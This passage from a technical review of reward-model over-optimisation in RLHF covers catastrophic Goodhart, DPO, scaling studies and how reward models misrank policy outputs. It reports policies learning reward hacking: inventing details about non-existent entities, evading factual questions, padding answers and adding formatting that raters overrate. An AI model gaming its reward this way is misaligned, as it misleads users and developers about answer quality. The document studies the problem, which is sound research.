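Rocha and colleagues claim unbounded growth only for networks that neither cap their output nor rescale their internal states, and they accept the finding that other networks drift towards a constant. Reward models fall between the two cases, so neither result settles how they behave. Their scores have no explicit cap, but most language models rescale the final internal state to a roughly fixed size before the last layer turns it into a score. The score therefore depends mainly on the direction of that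 state and cannot grow without limit. It can still rise as the state turns towards the direction that the last layer scores highest, and the maximum may be far above any score in the training data.

### What heavy-tailed errors would do

The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage from overrated responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it can depends on how often extreme scores occur. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

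"Catastrophic Goodhart" models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The proof constructs a policy that writes nearly the same responses as the starting policy, but slightly more often writes one with an enormous score.

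Suppose a response from the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses, and a policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Scores above a million occur once in a billion billion responses. Producing them once in 100,000 responses also adds about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. The policy can therefore get the same increase in reward with less KL divergence by using more extreme responses. If the tail were light, with the probability of a score above t equal to e^(−t), the same two changes would each add about 10 points at a KL divergence of about 10, so using more extreme responses would not reduce the divergence.

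If the enormous scores come from errors, the policy gains reward without becoming better, because nearly all its responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that when the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's true quality grow without limit.

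They then looked at two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were roughly normal, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by a language model, which suggests light tails in both cases. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting. Using the best of them 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

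If OpenAI's reward models were like these two, errors independent of quality can't explain the OpenAI curves, because light-tailed errors of that kind would not have made the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because errors and quality are connected, so that whatever earns undeserved reward also makes the response worse. They leave open the possibility that a stronger search would find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had them.

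If heavy tails did appear, a different penalty might help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes the policy more for making very rare responses common. It proves that this prevents unlimited inflation for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones but not the 1/t³ tail in the example above.

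### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It treats

β · log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting policy)

as the response's score and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to it. Since no reward model ever scores the policy's new responses, one might expect over-optimisation to disappear.

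Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the policy's win rate rose and then fell. When β let the policy move far, it was often best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, a method whose loss discourages very large score gaps.

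The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula did. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that very different policies can minimize the loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain only two comparisons, one in which the first response beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The loss is lowest whenever these two responses have equal scores. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that almost always writes the third response, which no rater has seen. In small simulations, all three methods moved probability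 to unseen responses. The score in DPO is a ratio of probabilities, so giving an unseen response more probability means scoring it higher.

Length alone predicted these scores on the policies' own responses much better for the smaller models, which suggests that weak models carry simple patterns further beyond the data. The upward-extrapolation argument depends on this behaviour, observed here in language models.

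### Replications with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report the closest recent counterpart to the OpenAI study in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on Qwen3 language models, have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. This peak grew in line with √(log M), so each doubling of the data raised it by less than the one before. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, log M fitted nearly as well as √(log M) (R² of 0.990 against 0.992).

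Their theory explains why returns from more data diminish so fast. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M responses is on average at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. That limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third.

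The theory also bears on the dispute between flattening and inflation. Its ideal proxy gives every response outside the comparisons the same average score, because it has no information about them. A policy trained on this proxy stops improving once it has used all the information in the data, but it does not get worse on average, however far it is allowed to move. A reward model should therefore give flat scores to unfamiliar responses when it has no information about them. If the gold score falls, the proxy must be scoring some responses higher than its data justify.

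Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, whereas Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using judges that pick the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the data for the smaller judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the policy's gold Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold judge would prefer a story from the policy at its peak over one from the later policy about 85% of the time.

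The fall was sometimes smaller. Across eight matched pairs of runs, policies lost an average of 130 points from peak to finish with judges that reasoned before answering, and 60 with judges that answered directly. With a reasoning judge, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect, but they measured the peak by KL divergence rather than training step, so the two results may be compatible. Allowing the policy to move further from its starting point raised its peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 over the range tested, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself.

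Some smaller results also indicate that the problem persists. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) again finds a rise and fall under best-of-n. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), within 200 training steps, policies over-optimised a reward model that predicted only a number, and they did so again after every update of the reward model. More encouragingly, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds that over-optimisation shrank with each round of retraining, although the gains began to level off after three rounds. Graders that use written rubrics can also be over-optimised. In one pair of tests in *Rubric Dropout*, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

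All these studies depend on a gold judge, and Raychev and colleagues give reasons for caution about theirs. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this is little evidence of how well it judges stories from a heavily trained policy. In one of the runs it rated highly, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. It also rated the best stories from policies trained by direct-answer judges clearly higher than the best from policies trained by the other kind of judge, but a different language model preferred them in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

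## The view that errors among the best answers matter most

A reward model can give unfamiliar outputs of any quality scores that are too high or too close together. On the third view, most of these errors hardly matter, because a poor response loses probability during training as long as its score stays low. The errors that matter are those on very good responses, which are rare in the reward model's data and which training pushes the policy to write.

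Comparisons between two very good responses are even rarer. Suppose developers collect 100,000 preference pairs, each made of two independent responses from the starting policy. About 2,000 of the 200,000 responses will be in that policy's top 1%, but only about 10 pairs will contain two of them. Once the policy has improved enough to usually write at that level, further progress depends on distinctions that the reward model had to learn from those 10 pairs.

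### Two reward models that diverge as scores rise

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy on the first model's scores and used the second model only as a check. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policy's responses higher than the second did. Larger reward models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were more robust than smaller ones.

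This test detects only errors that the two models do not share. If raters in both halves liked confident answers too much, both models would overrate those answers and their scores would still agree. In these runs, the policy also wrote at most 32 tokens (word fragments) per response, which left little room for padding. The responses became less familiar as their scores rose, so the divergence fits both this view and the previous section's.

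On ordinary held-out pairs, the reward models were well calibrated, particularly those trained only on helpfulness data. But when Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower even a perfect reward model's accuracy, because a calibrated model should be right only 62% of the time when two scores differ by 0.5. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the models are miscalibrated on high-scoring pairs.

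The final reward model, trained on responses of every kind, ranked 74% of pairs correctly when the initial model had written the responses, 70% when an earlier reward model had picked each response as the best of several candidates (usually 16), and 67% when policies trained by reinforcement learning had written them. Some of that decline may have occurred because raters found the better responses hard to rank.

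The scores also predicted larger improvements during training than crowdworkers' choices between successive versions of the policy showed. But much of the discrepancy arose because the policy added one reply to an existing conversation in training, whereas the crowdworkers talked with it from the start.

Problems among the highest-scoring answers were clearest for harmful requests. For these, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses and continued the conversation from there, so the data contained few thoughtful replies. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but very little about what an excellent answer would be. The policy's scores on such prompts reached the upper end of the range in the data. Earlier policies in the project had answered almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure.

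### Why the highest scores dominate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive the importance of the top from the standard KL-penalised objective. The policy that maximises this objective is known exactly:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting policy, r the proxy reward and β the price of KL divergence. Each response's starting probability is multiplied by an exponential function of its score, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the starting policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy then draws 63% of its responses from the top tenth of scores and fewer than one in 10,000 from the bottom tenth.

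Their Theorem 1 treats the proxy as a function f of true quality, so that every response of quality q gets the score f(q). It makes two assumptions. For each prompt, the quality of the starting policy's responses is uniform between 0 and 1. The proxy may give the wrong scores to the wrong responses, but the scores as a whole must keep that same uniform distribution. Two results follow for the optimal policy:

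KL divergence = ((1/β − 1)e^(1/β) + 1) / (e^(1/β) − 1) − log(β(e^(1/β) − 1))

average quality = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

The first formula does not contain f, so two proxies with different errors move the policy equally far at the same β. In the second formula, u is a proxy score and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of responses with that score. The exponential factor gives the highest scores most of the weight. Because quality is uniformly distributed, average quality is also the policy's win rate against the starting policy.

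Zhang and colleagues compare a proxy that reverses the order of the best c% of responses ("top c% wrong") with one that reverses the order of the worst c% ("worst c% wrong"). For c = 10 and β = 0.1, an exact proxy gives an average quality of 0.900. Reversing the top tenth lowers this average by 0.010, and reversing the bottom tenth lowers it by about 0.000001. The first loss is exp(0.9/β) times the second, or about 8,100 times here, and this ratio grows as optimisation gets stronger.

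Their curves show the same asymmetry. When the reward model misgrades the top responses, the win rate looks acceptable at small KL divergences but collapses at larger ones. When it ranks the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest, the win rate soon approaches the best achievable curve. They conclude that over-optimisation arises mainly from errors among high-reward responses.

The more responses the proxy reverses, the further quality falls. As β approaches zero, the "top c% wrong" policy converges to the response with the lowest true quality in the reversed group, so quality tends to 1 − c/100. If the proxy reverses the top 10%, quality tends to 0.90, far above the starting average of 0.50. Quality would fall below that average only if the proxy reversed more than half of all responses.

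The more recent *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a network learns a proxy, rather than assuming the policy is given a fixed one. It studies a two-layer network in an idealised setting where the reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input. The exponential can amplify mild errors where reward is high, so lowering β increases the harm from these errors as well as the possible gain, which limits how low β can usefully go.

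One response is to train the reward model with extra weight on high-reward examples. But Higuchi and colleagues show that if an imperfect earlier reward model supplies the weights, its errors add to the new model's, and the range of useful values for β shrinks.

### Ties at the top cost less than reversals

Theorem 1 does not cover ties. A proxy that gives many responses the same score no longer has a uniform distribution of scores, which breaks the second assumption. The flattening view is about scores that tie or nearly tie, so the theorem cannot by itself show how much flattening at the top would cost. A more general result in the same paper, Proposition 1, can, because it holds for any f:

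average quality = E[q · exp(f(q)/β)] / E[exp(f(q)/β)],

where the averages run over the starting policy's responses.

This example compares three proxies, again with quality uniform between 0 and 1. The first is exact. The second is exact up to 0.9 and gives every better response a score of 0.9. The third reverses the order of the top tenth of responses.

| β | Quality, exact | Quality, top tied | Quality, top reversed | KL, exact or reversed | KL, tied |
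|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.890 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.917 | 0.923 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.938 | 0.919 | 2.91 | 1.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.945 | 0.910 | 3.61 | 2.12 |
| towards 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | no limit | 2.30 |

With ties, the policy ends up spread evenly over the top tenth of answers, whose average quality is 0.95. Its KL divergence cannot exceed ln 10, about 2.30, because all the answers in that group have the same score. With reversed scores, the policy keeps changing, and its average quality peaks at about 0.925 before falling towards 0.90. This is a mild version of the rise and fall in the OpenAI experiment.

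At β = 0.10 and 0.05, the tied proxy does slightly worse than the reversed one, but only because its lower top scores move the policy less. At an equal KL divergence of 1.56, the tied proxy does better, with 0.917 against 0.908. Under strong optimisation, a reward model is therefore safer if it scores the best responses equally than if it ranks them in the wrong order.

Shrinking all the scores together without changing their order does even less harm to the optimal policy. If every score difference shrinks to a fraction s of its proper size, the optimal policy is the one an unshrunken proxy would give with a KL coefficient of β/s, so a developer can undo the damage by lowering β to s·β. These calculations describe the best policy for a given proxy, not the time needed to reach it, and Razin and colleagues attribute the harm from low reward variance to that time.

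### Rubrics that separate excellent answers

Zhang and colleagues needed examples of excellent answers to make rewards more accurate for the best responses, but the starting policy seldom writes such answers. Stronger models write them readily, but a reward model trained on those models' answers may learn to recognise their style. The researchers therefore used rubrics of weighted yes-or-no criteria, so that style should matter only if a criterion mentions it.

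GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from each prompt alone. The researchers then gave it two answers and the current rubric, and asked for changes to the rubric that would better distinguish the answers. In the iterative version, they scored a pool of candidate answers with the latest rubric, used the top two to refine it again, and repeated the process.

In one of their medical examples, two answers about a girl with eye pain, chills and double vision both correctly diagnosed a blood clot in a large vein behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. Under the refined rubric, whose criteria included whether the answer called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, they scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

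The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on each kind of rubric. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger, fully trained version. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" pool from 16 leading models. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Rubric refined with | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
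|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| 1 good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| 1 great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| 4 great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| 4 great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

Before training, the model won between 4% and 11% of comparisons. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubric or on one refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on a rubric refined with several diverse pairs declined much later.

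GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies. The researchers used one model for both so that disagreement between a rubric writer and a separate judge would not affect the comparison, but refinement may partly have moved the rubrics closer to that model's preferences. Results on benchmarks with expert-written criteria offer some reassurance. On HealthBench, the score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the best one.

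It is harder to establish whether accuracy at the top caused the gains. The researchers measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B (the high-reward region) and from the untrained base model (the low-reward region). Between the initial rubric and the one using four great pairs, agreement rose from 40.3% to 49.2% in the high-reward region and from 66.2% to 68.9% in the low-reward region. Because agreement rose in both regions, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of accuracy at the top.

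Replacing one good pair with one great pair is a better test. Agreement rose from 42.2% to 45.8% in the high region and fell from 67.9% to 66.7% in the low region, and the trained policies won more often on all four sets of prompts. However, the diverse rubrics produced the best policies even though their agreement in the high region (47.9%) was slightly lower than that of four great pairs. With 1,000 prompts, a gap that small could be due to chance.

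Another weakness of the measure is that it counts ties as errors, which is how agreement can fall below the 50% expected from guessing. Refinement may have turned ties into correct rankings or corrected reversals, and the calculation above shows that these changes help the policy by different amounts.

Ordinary reward models gained less from excellent answers. On health prompts, training the reward model on pairs from the policy itself led to a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged at about 0.303, which suggests that the reward model had learned from the added pairs to favor features that impress a judge without improving the medical content. Each set contained only 5,000 pairs, though, and Zhang and colleagues point out that other developers have trained good reward models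 on answers from other systems with up to 20 million examples.

### Poor answers with top scores

The exponential in Theorem 1 applies to the proxy score, not to true quality. Suppose a proxy swaps the scores of the worst tenth of responses with those of the best tenth, keeping the order within each group. The scores are still uniform, so the theorem applies, and as β approaches zero the policy's quality tends to 0.10. Misjudging bad responses in this way lowers quality far more than any reversal among the best responses. The "worst c% wrong" case looks harmless because it shuffles poor responses only among themselves.

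*Chasing the Tail* therefore supports a narrower claim than its conclusion about high-quality outputs, namely that a reward model must be accurate on the responses it scores highest, some of which may be poor.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of this kind, in which the proxy is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward.

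| Answer | Starting probability | Quality | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the starting policy, the proxy is positively correlated with quality because the misleading answer is rare. Average quality starts at 0.74 and rises to 0.85 at β = 0.02. It then falls to 0.55 at β = 0.005 and tends to 0.40 as the policy settles on the worst of the three answers. To prevent this fall, the reward model has to stop overrating answer 3, which is the problem the inflation view describes. Distinguishing excellent answers from good ones more accurately would not prevent it.

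Treating the proxy as a function of quality also rules out errors that depend on length or style alone, because two equally good answers must get the same score even if one is twice as long or much more polished. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this restriction by mapping a response's rank under the proxy to its true reward instead. If g(u) is the average quality of all responses at proxy rank u, the quality formula in Theorem 1 still holds with g(u) in place of f⁻¹(u), whatever caused the errors.

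In this form, large errors among the top responses do not necessarily reduce quality. If g keeps rising, the highest-scoring responses are still the best on average, and stronger optimisation still helps. In an extreme case, Kwa and colleagues proved that quality can grow without limit despite independent, light-tailed errors. They also proved this for selection that keeps only responses scoring above a rising threshold. Quality falls only where g turns down, which means that the responses with the very highest scores are worse than those scoring just below them.

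Length can at least make g flat. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal reasoning, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the answers grew until many reached the maximum length allowed. The true reward stayed near zero, so the answers got neither better nor worse.

Rubrics do not remove this risk, because an answer can meet more criteria by containing more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how a plain rubric's reward responded to deliberate edits before any training. Adding a needless test to an answer raised the reward slightly, by 0.3, so reinforcement learning on that rubric would favour an answer with the test over the same answer without it.

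## Whether reward models still rank a changed policy's outputs correctly

The three views lead to different predictions about how often the reward model will agree with a trusted grader on which of two responses is better, when a partly trained policy wrote both to the same prompt. If scores flatten, agreement should fall towards chance once the remaining gaps between scores are smaller than the reward model's errors. If scores are inflated, disagreement should occur mainly on pairs that contain an overrated response. If the problem lies among the best answers, the reward model should do well on most pairs and badly on pairs of excellent ones.

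### Narrower policies also produce closer scores

In the Fudan experiments with MetaRM, the score differences may have shrunk only because the policy's responses had grown more alike. Suppose the quality of the policy's responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1 before training and 0.5 afterwards. The spread of a perfect reward model's scores would also halve, so the variance of the score differences would fall from 2 to 0.5. It would fall by the same amount if the responses stayed as varied as before and the reward model halved every score difference.

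Gold scores for the same pairs would separate these causes. The average proxy gap per point of gold gap stays at 1 if only the policy has narrowed, and drops to 0.5 if only the scores have flattened. Comparing fixed pairs that have equal gold gaps but differ in unfamiliarity would also separate them.

The closest measurements only partly answer this question. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which covers training an image model to show clothes on people, argues that a rubric-based judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality at different stages of training. The judge marked 11% of rubric items as failed in the first five steps, 3% around step 40 and 19% by the end. But the images were changing too, so these rates do not show how much of the variation came from the judge. The 3% failure rate also looks more like a score ceiling than a reaction to unfamiliar images.

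Accuracy is open to the same confusion. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse a proxy score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. On random pairs of responses, accuracy then works out at

½ + arctan(q/σ)/π,

where q is the standard deviation of quality and σ that of the noise. When q is twice σ, accuracy is 85%. If the policy narrows until q equals σ, accuracy falls to 75%, and if q halves again, to 65%, although the reward model's errors have not grown.

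### Accuracy on pairs from the current policy

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) came closest to the simple check. They trained policies on preference labels from a fixed reward model, which had learned from 50,000 preferences. They then compared the reward model's choices with the gold reward's on pairs of outputs from the current policy, leaving out pairs with tied gold rewards. The main tasks were artificial so that a formula could supply the gold reward. One rewarded using as many words as possible from a list of 30, and another working through an arithmetic expression without mistakes.

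Accuracy fell in most of the tasks as training went on, especially in those two, sometimes to about 50%. This rules out the mildest form of flattening there, in which every gap shrinks but the order stays the same. It does not show whether noise was larger than the remaining gaps or the reward model had begun to give higher scores for the wrong features.

Harder pairs may explain part of the fall. Once a policy uses most of the listed words, two of its responses may differ by only one or two, and excluding exact ties does not remove such close pairs. But a second comparison suggests that the reward model also contributed. Singhal and colleagues compared a fixed reward model with a copy that was updated on new gold labels during training. The updated model's accuracy held steady or improved, while the fixed model was often less accurate on the same responses, so the pairs still differed in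 ways that a reward model could learn. The language models were very small, with 125 million parameters for most of the artificial tasks and 1.3 billion for arithmetic. In a more realistic chat setting, the updated model's advantage was smaller.

Ackermann and colleagues saw the same decline in a toy problem where the "responses" were points on a plane. Their reward model ranked points from the starting policy well, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. The reward model had only four hidden units and the true reward had many peaks, so the model could hardly have been accurate everywhere. The example shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is in language models.

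*It Takes Two* tested reward models against human judgments rather than a formula. Two policies of different quality each answered 1,000 prompts, and annotators chose the better answer without knowing which policy had written it. The best of the paper's ten reward models disagreed with the annotators on 35% of pairs according to the abstract, and on about 40% according to the main text.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The policies appear to be the supervised ones from before reinforcement learning, so the mismatch did not come from training against the reward model, and people disagree with one another almost as often. The paper suggests that the mismatch explains the plateau in final policy quality, which it calls "saturation", but it did not test whether scores bunched together. Removing the prompts that caused the mismatch did improve the final policy, though this may be partly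 because it removed prompts on which people's preferences were unclear.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports much better figures. A randomly chosen correct answer from the changing policy scored above a randomly chosen wrong one 95.6% of the time. Mathematics suits this test because an answer is either right or wrong, so the gap in gold score between a right answer and a wrong one stays the same even if the policy narrows.

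However, that figure pools answers to different problems, and it is easier to score a correct answer to an easy problem above a wrong answer to a hard one than to rank two attempts at the same problem. The policy update depends on comparisons between answers to the same problem. In groups where only one of the eight answers was correct, the judge ranked it highest 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

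The judge also did worse on hard problems. In a run restricted to problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the pooled figure fell to 89%, and the judge estimated the average chance of a correct answer at 28% when the true rate was 17%. But the share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout the run, so these errors seem to have come from the difficulty of the problems rather than from any drift in how the policy wrote. The runs lasted only 50 or 100 steps, and the company that built the judge carried out the tests.

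Anthropic's reward model falls between these extremes, with 67% accuracy on responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The measurements do not show that reward models generally fall to chance accuracy. The largest drops in accuracy come from small models on artificial tasks, and the best results come from a 27-billion-parameter judge on questions with definite answers.

### Errors that training ignores and errors it amplifies

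Average accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some wrong rankings affect training more than others. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows this most clearly. It trained Qwen and Llama policies with between 1 and 2 billion parameters against reward models built on the same two families. Both reward models ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Two larger reward models supplied the gold score, and all scores were expressed in standard deviations of the starting policies' scores.

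They measured the share of the proxy gain that the gold score did not back:

1 − (gain in gold score ÷ gain in proxy score).

In one run this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, and the gold score stopped improving after about step 370. By the end of training, the share averaged between 41% and 66% across the four pairings of policy and reward model. If the reward models' errors had been independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would have made up the same fraction of the gain throughout. The rising share therefore suggests that the scores became less reliable as the policy changed.

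The researchers then tested two specific faults. The first was adopting a wrong answer suggested alongside a factual question. Responses that did so had gold scores 0.40 to 1.43 lower than those that did not, but the reward models gave both nearly the same proxy score, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18. Training hardly changed how often the policies committed this fault.

For the second, they asked about studies, towns and companies that do not exist. On the starting policies' responses, the Qwen-based reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 above an admission of uncertainty. Policies trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% for the original Qwen policy and 95% for the Llama one. The Llama-based reward model favoured responses that avoided the question, and policies trained on it learned to avoid even ordinary factual questions. The Qwen policy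 left 67% of these unanswered, up from 10%, and the Llama policy left 98% unanswered, up from 21%.

A fault thus persisted when the reward model scored answers with and without it about equally, and favouring the faulty answers made it spread. The first comparison is imperfect because each policy gave only one answer per question, so the scores compared came from different prompts, and some prompts may get higher scores overall than others. The change in the policies' behaviour does not depend on that comparison.

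Wang and colleagues also searched for pairs of responses to the same prompt that had nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy scores. In the 228 pairs they examined, the response with the higher proxy score more often had elaborate formatting, bulleted key points, a closing summary, a list of outside resources or a disclaimer. Flattening alone would have given these responses nearly equal proxy scores. Because they chose the pairs for their wide gaps, the number of pairs can't be used to estimate how common the error is.

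### Why benchmark accuracy predicts training results poorly

If some ranking errors matter far more than others, a reward model's overall accuracy should poorly predict the policy it produces. Wen and colleagues tested this by training ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. They used each in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, for 90 pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of ranked responses, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the result of best-of-n sampling but only 0.61 with that of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

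Razin and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that benchmarks contain other models' responses instead of the policy's own. Wen and colleagues replaced the benchmark's responses with ones from the model they were about to train. The correlation for PPO rose from 0.61 to about 0.65, within the margin of error, and the correlation for best-of-n fell. The explanation could still be right, because the new responses came from the model before training and could not reveal the reward model's errors on what it would write later.

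The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most predictive test pairs compared a highly ranked response with a middling one, while for best-of-n they compared a middling response with a poor one. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that PPO optimises more strongly and moves the policy further, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks good responses. This supports the view that errors among the best responses matter most, but only for reward models like those they tested, whose faults came from randomly reversed labels.

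RewardBench 2 scores also predicted best-of-n results well but PPO results poorly, and Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. Policies trained with PPO were markedly worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, or when its training prompts didn't match those used in PPO. A benchmark score measures only the reward model, so it cannot reflect how well that model suits a particular policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the leading reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

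But mismatched prompts cannot be the whole explanation. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models and measured the reward models' accuracy on the training prompts. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was still below 0.4, and it was negative for some models.

Their theory offers another reason, which is that some ranking errors do no harm and a few help. A response that scores below the policy's average generally loses probability, so it rarely matters whether the reward model ranks two such responses correctly. Helpful errors are more surprising. In the simple policy from the introduction, which stores one adjustable number per response, the exact update pushes each number by the response's probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response has a gold reward of 1 and a probability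 of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the pushes are

best: 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016

mediocre: 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284.

The mediocre response gets more than 17 times the push, and the policy can settle on it for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the policy would move directly to the best response. Shang and colleagues therefore designed a version of accuracy that ignores an error when all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was below 0.4.

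Another of their theorems shows that if two reward functions differ only on responses that are very unlikely at the start, policies trained on them stay close together for a given length of training. Errors on those responses therefore have little effect during that time. But the maximum starting probability for which the theorem guarantees this shrinks exponentially with training time. With response features of length 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, guaranteeing that the policies stay within one percentage point of each other for one unit of time requires a starting probability below about 1 in 2 million. For two units, the limit is about 1 in 50 billion. The theorem covers errors on outputs that are still rare, and long training makes unfamiliar outputs common.

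### How flat scores and a rising reward can coexist

A policy's average proxy score can rise even while its responses to each prompt score close together. Suppose a reward model's scores for unfamiliar responses are noise unrelated to quality, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two random responses then differ by about 0.23 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of that size implies that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response about 56% of the time, so the scores look almost flat. Yet selecting the highest-scoring response raises the score without improving quality. On average, the best of 10 responses scores 0.31 above the mean, the best of 100 scores 0.50 above it, and the best of 1,000 about 0.65.

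Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy for these scores raises the average proxy reward by 0.2²/0.05 = 0.8, at a KL divergence of 8. The standard deviation of its scores is still 0.2, so they look as tightly bunched as before, even though their average has risen by four standard deviations. A real policy can learn a feature that high-scoring responses share, such as a particular format, though it could not learn thousands of unrelated scoring errors.

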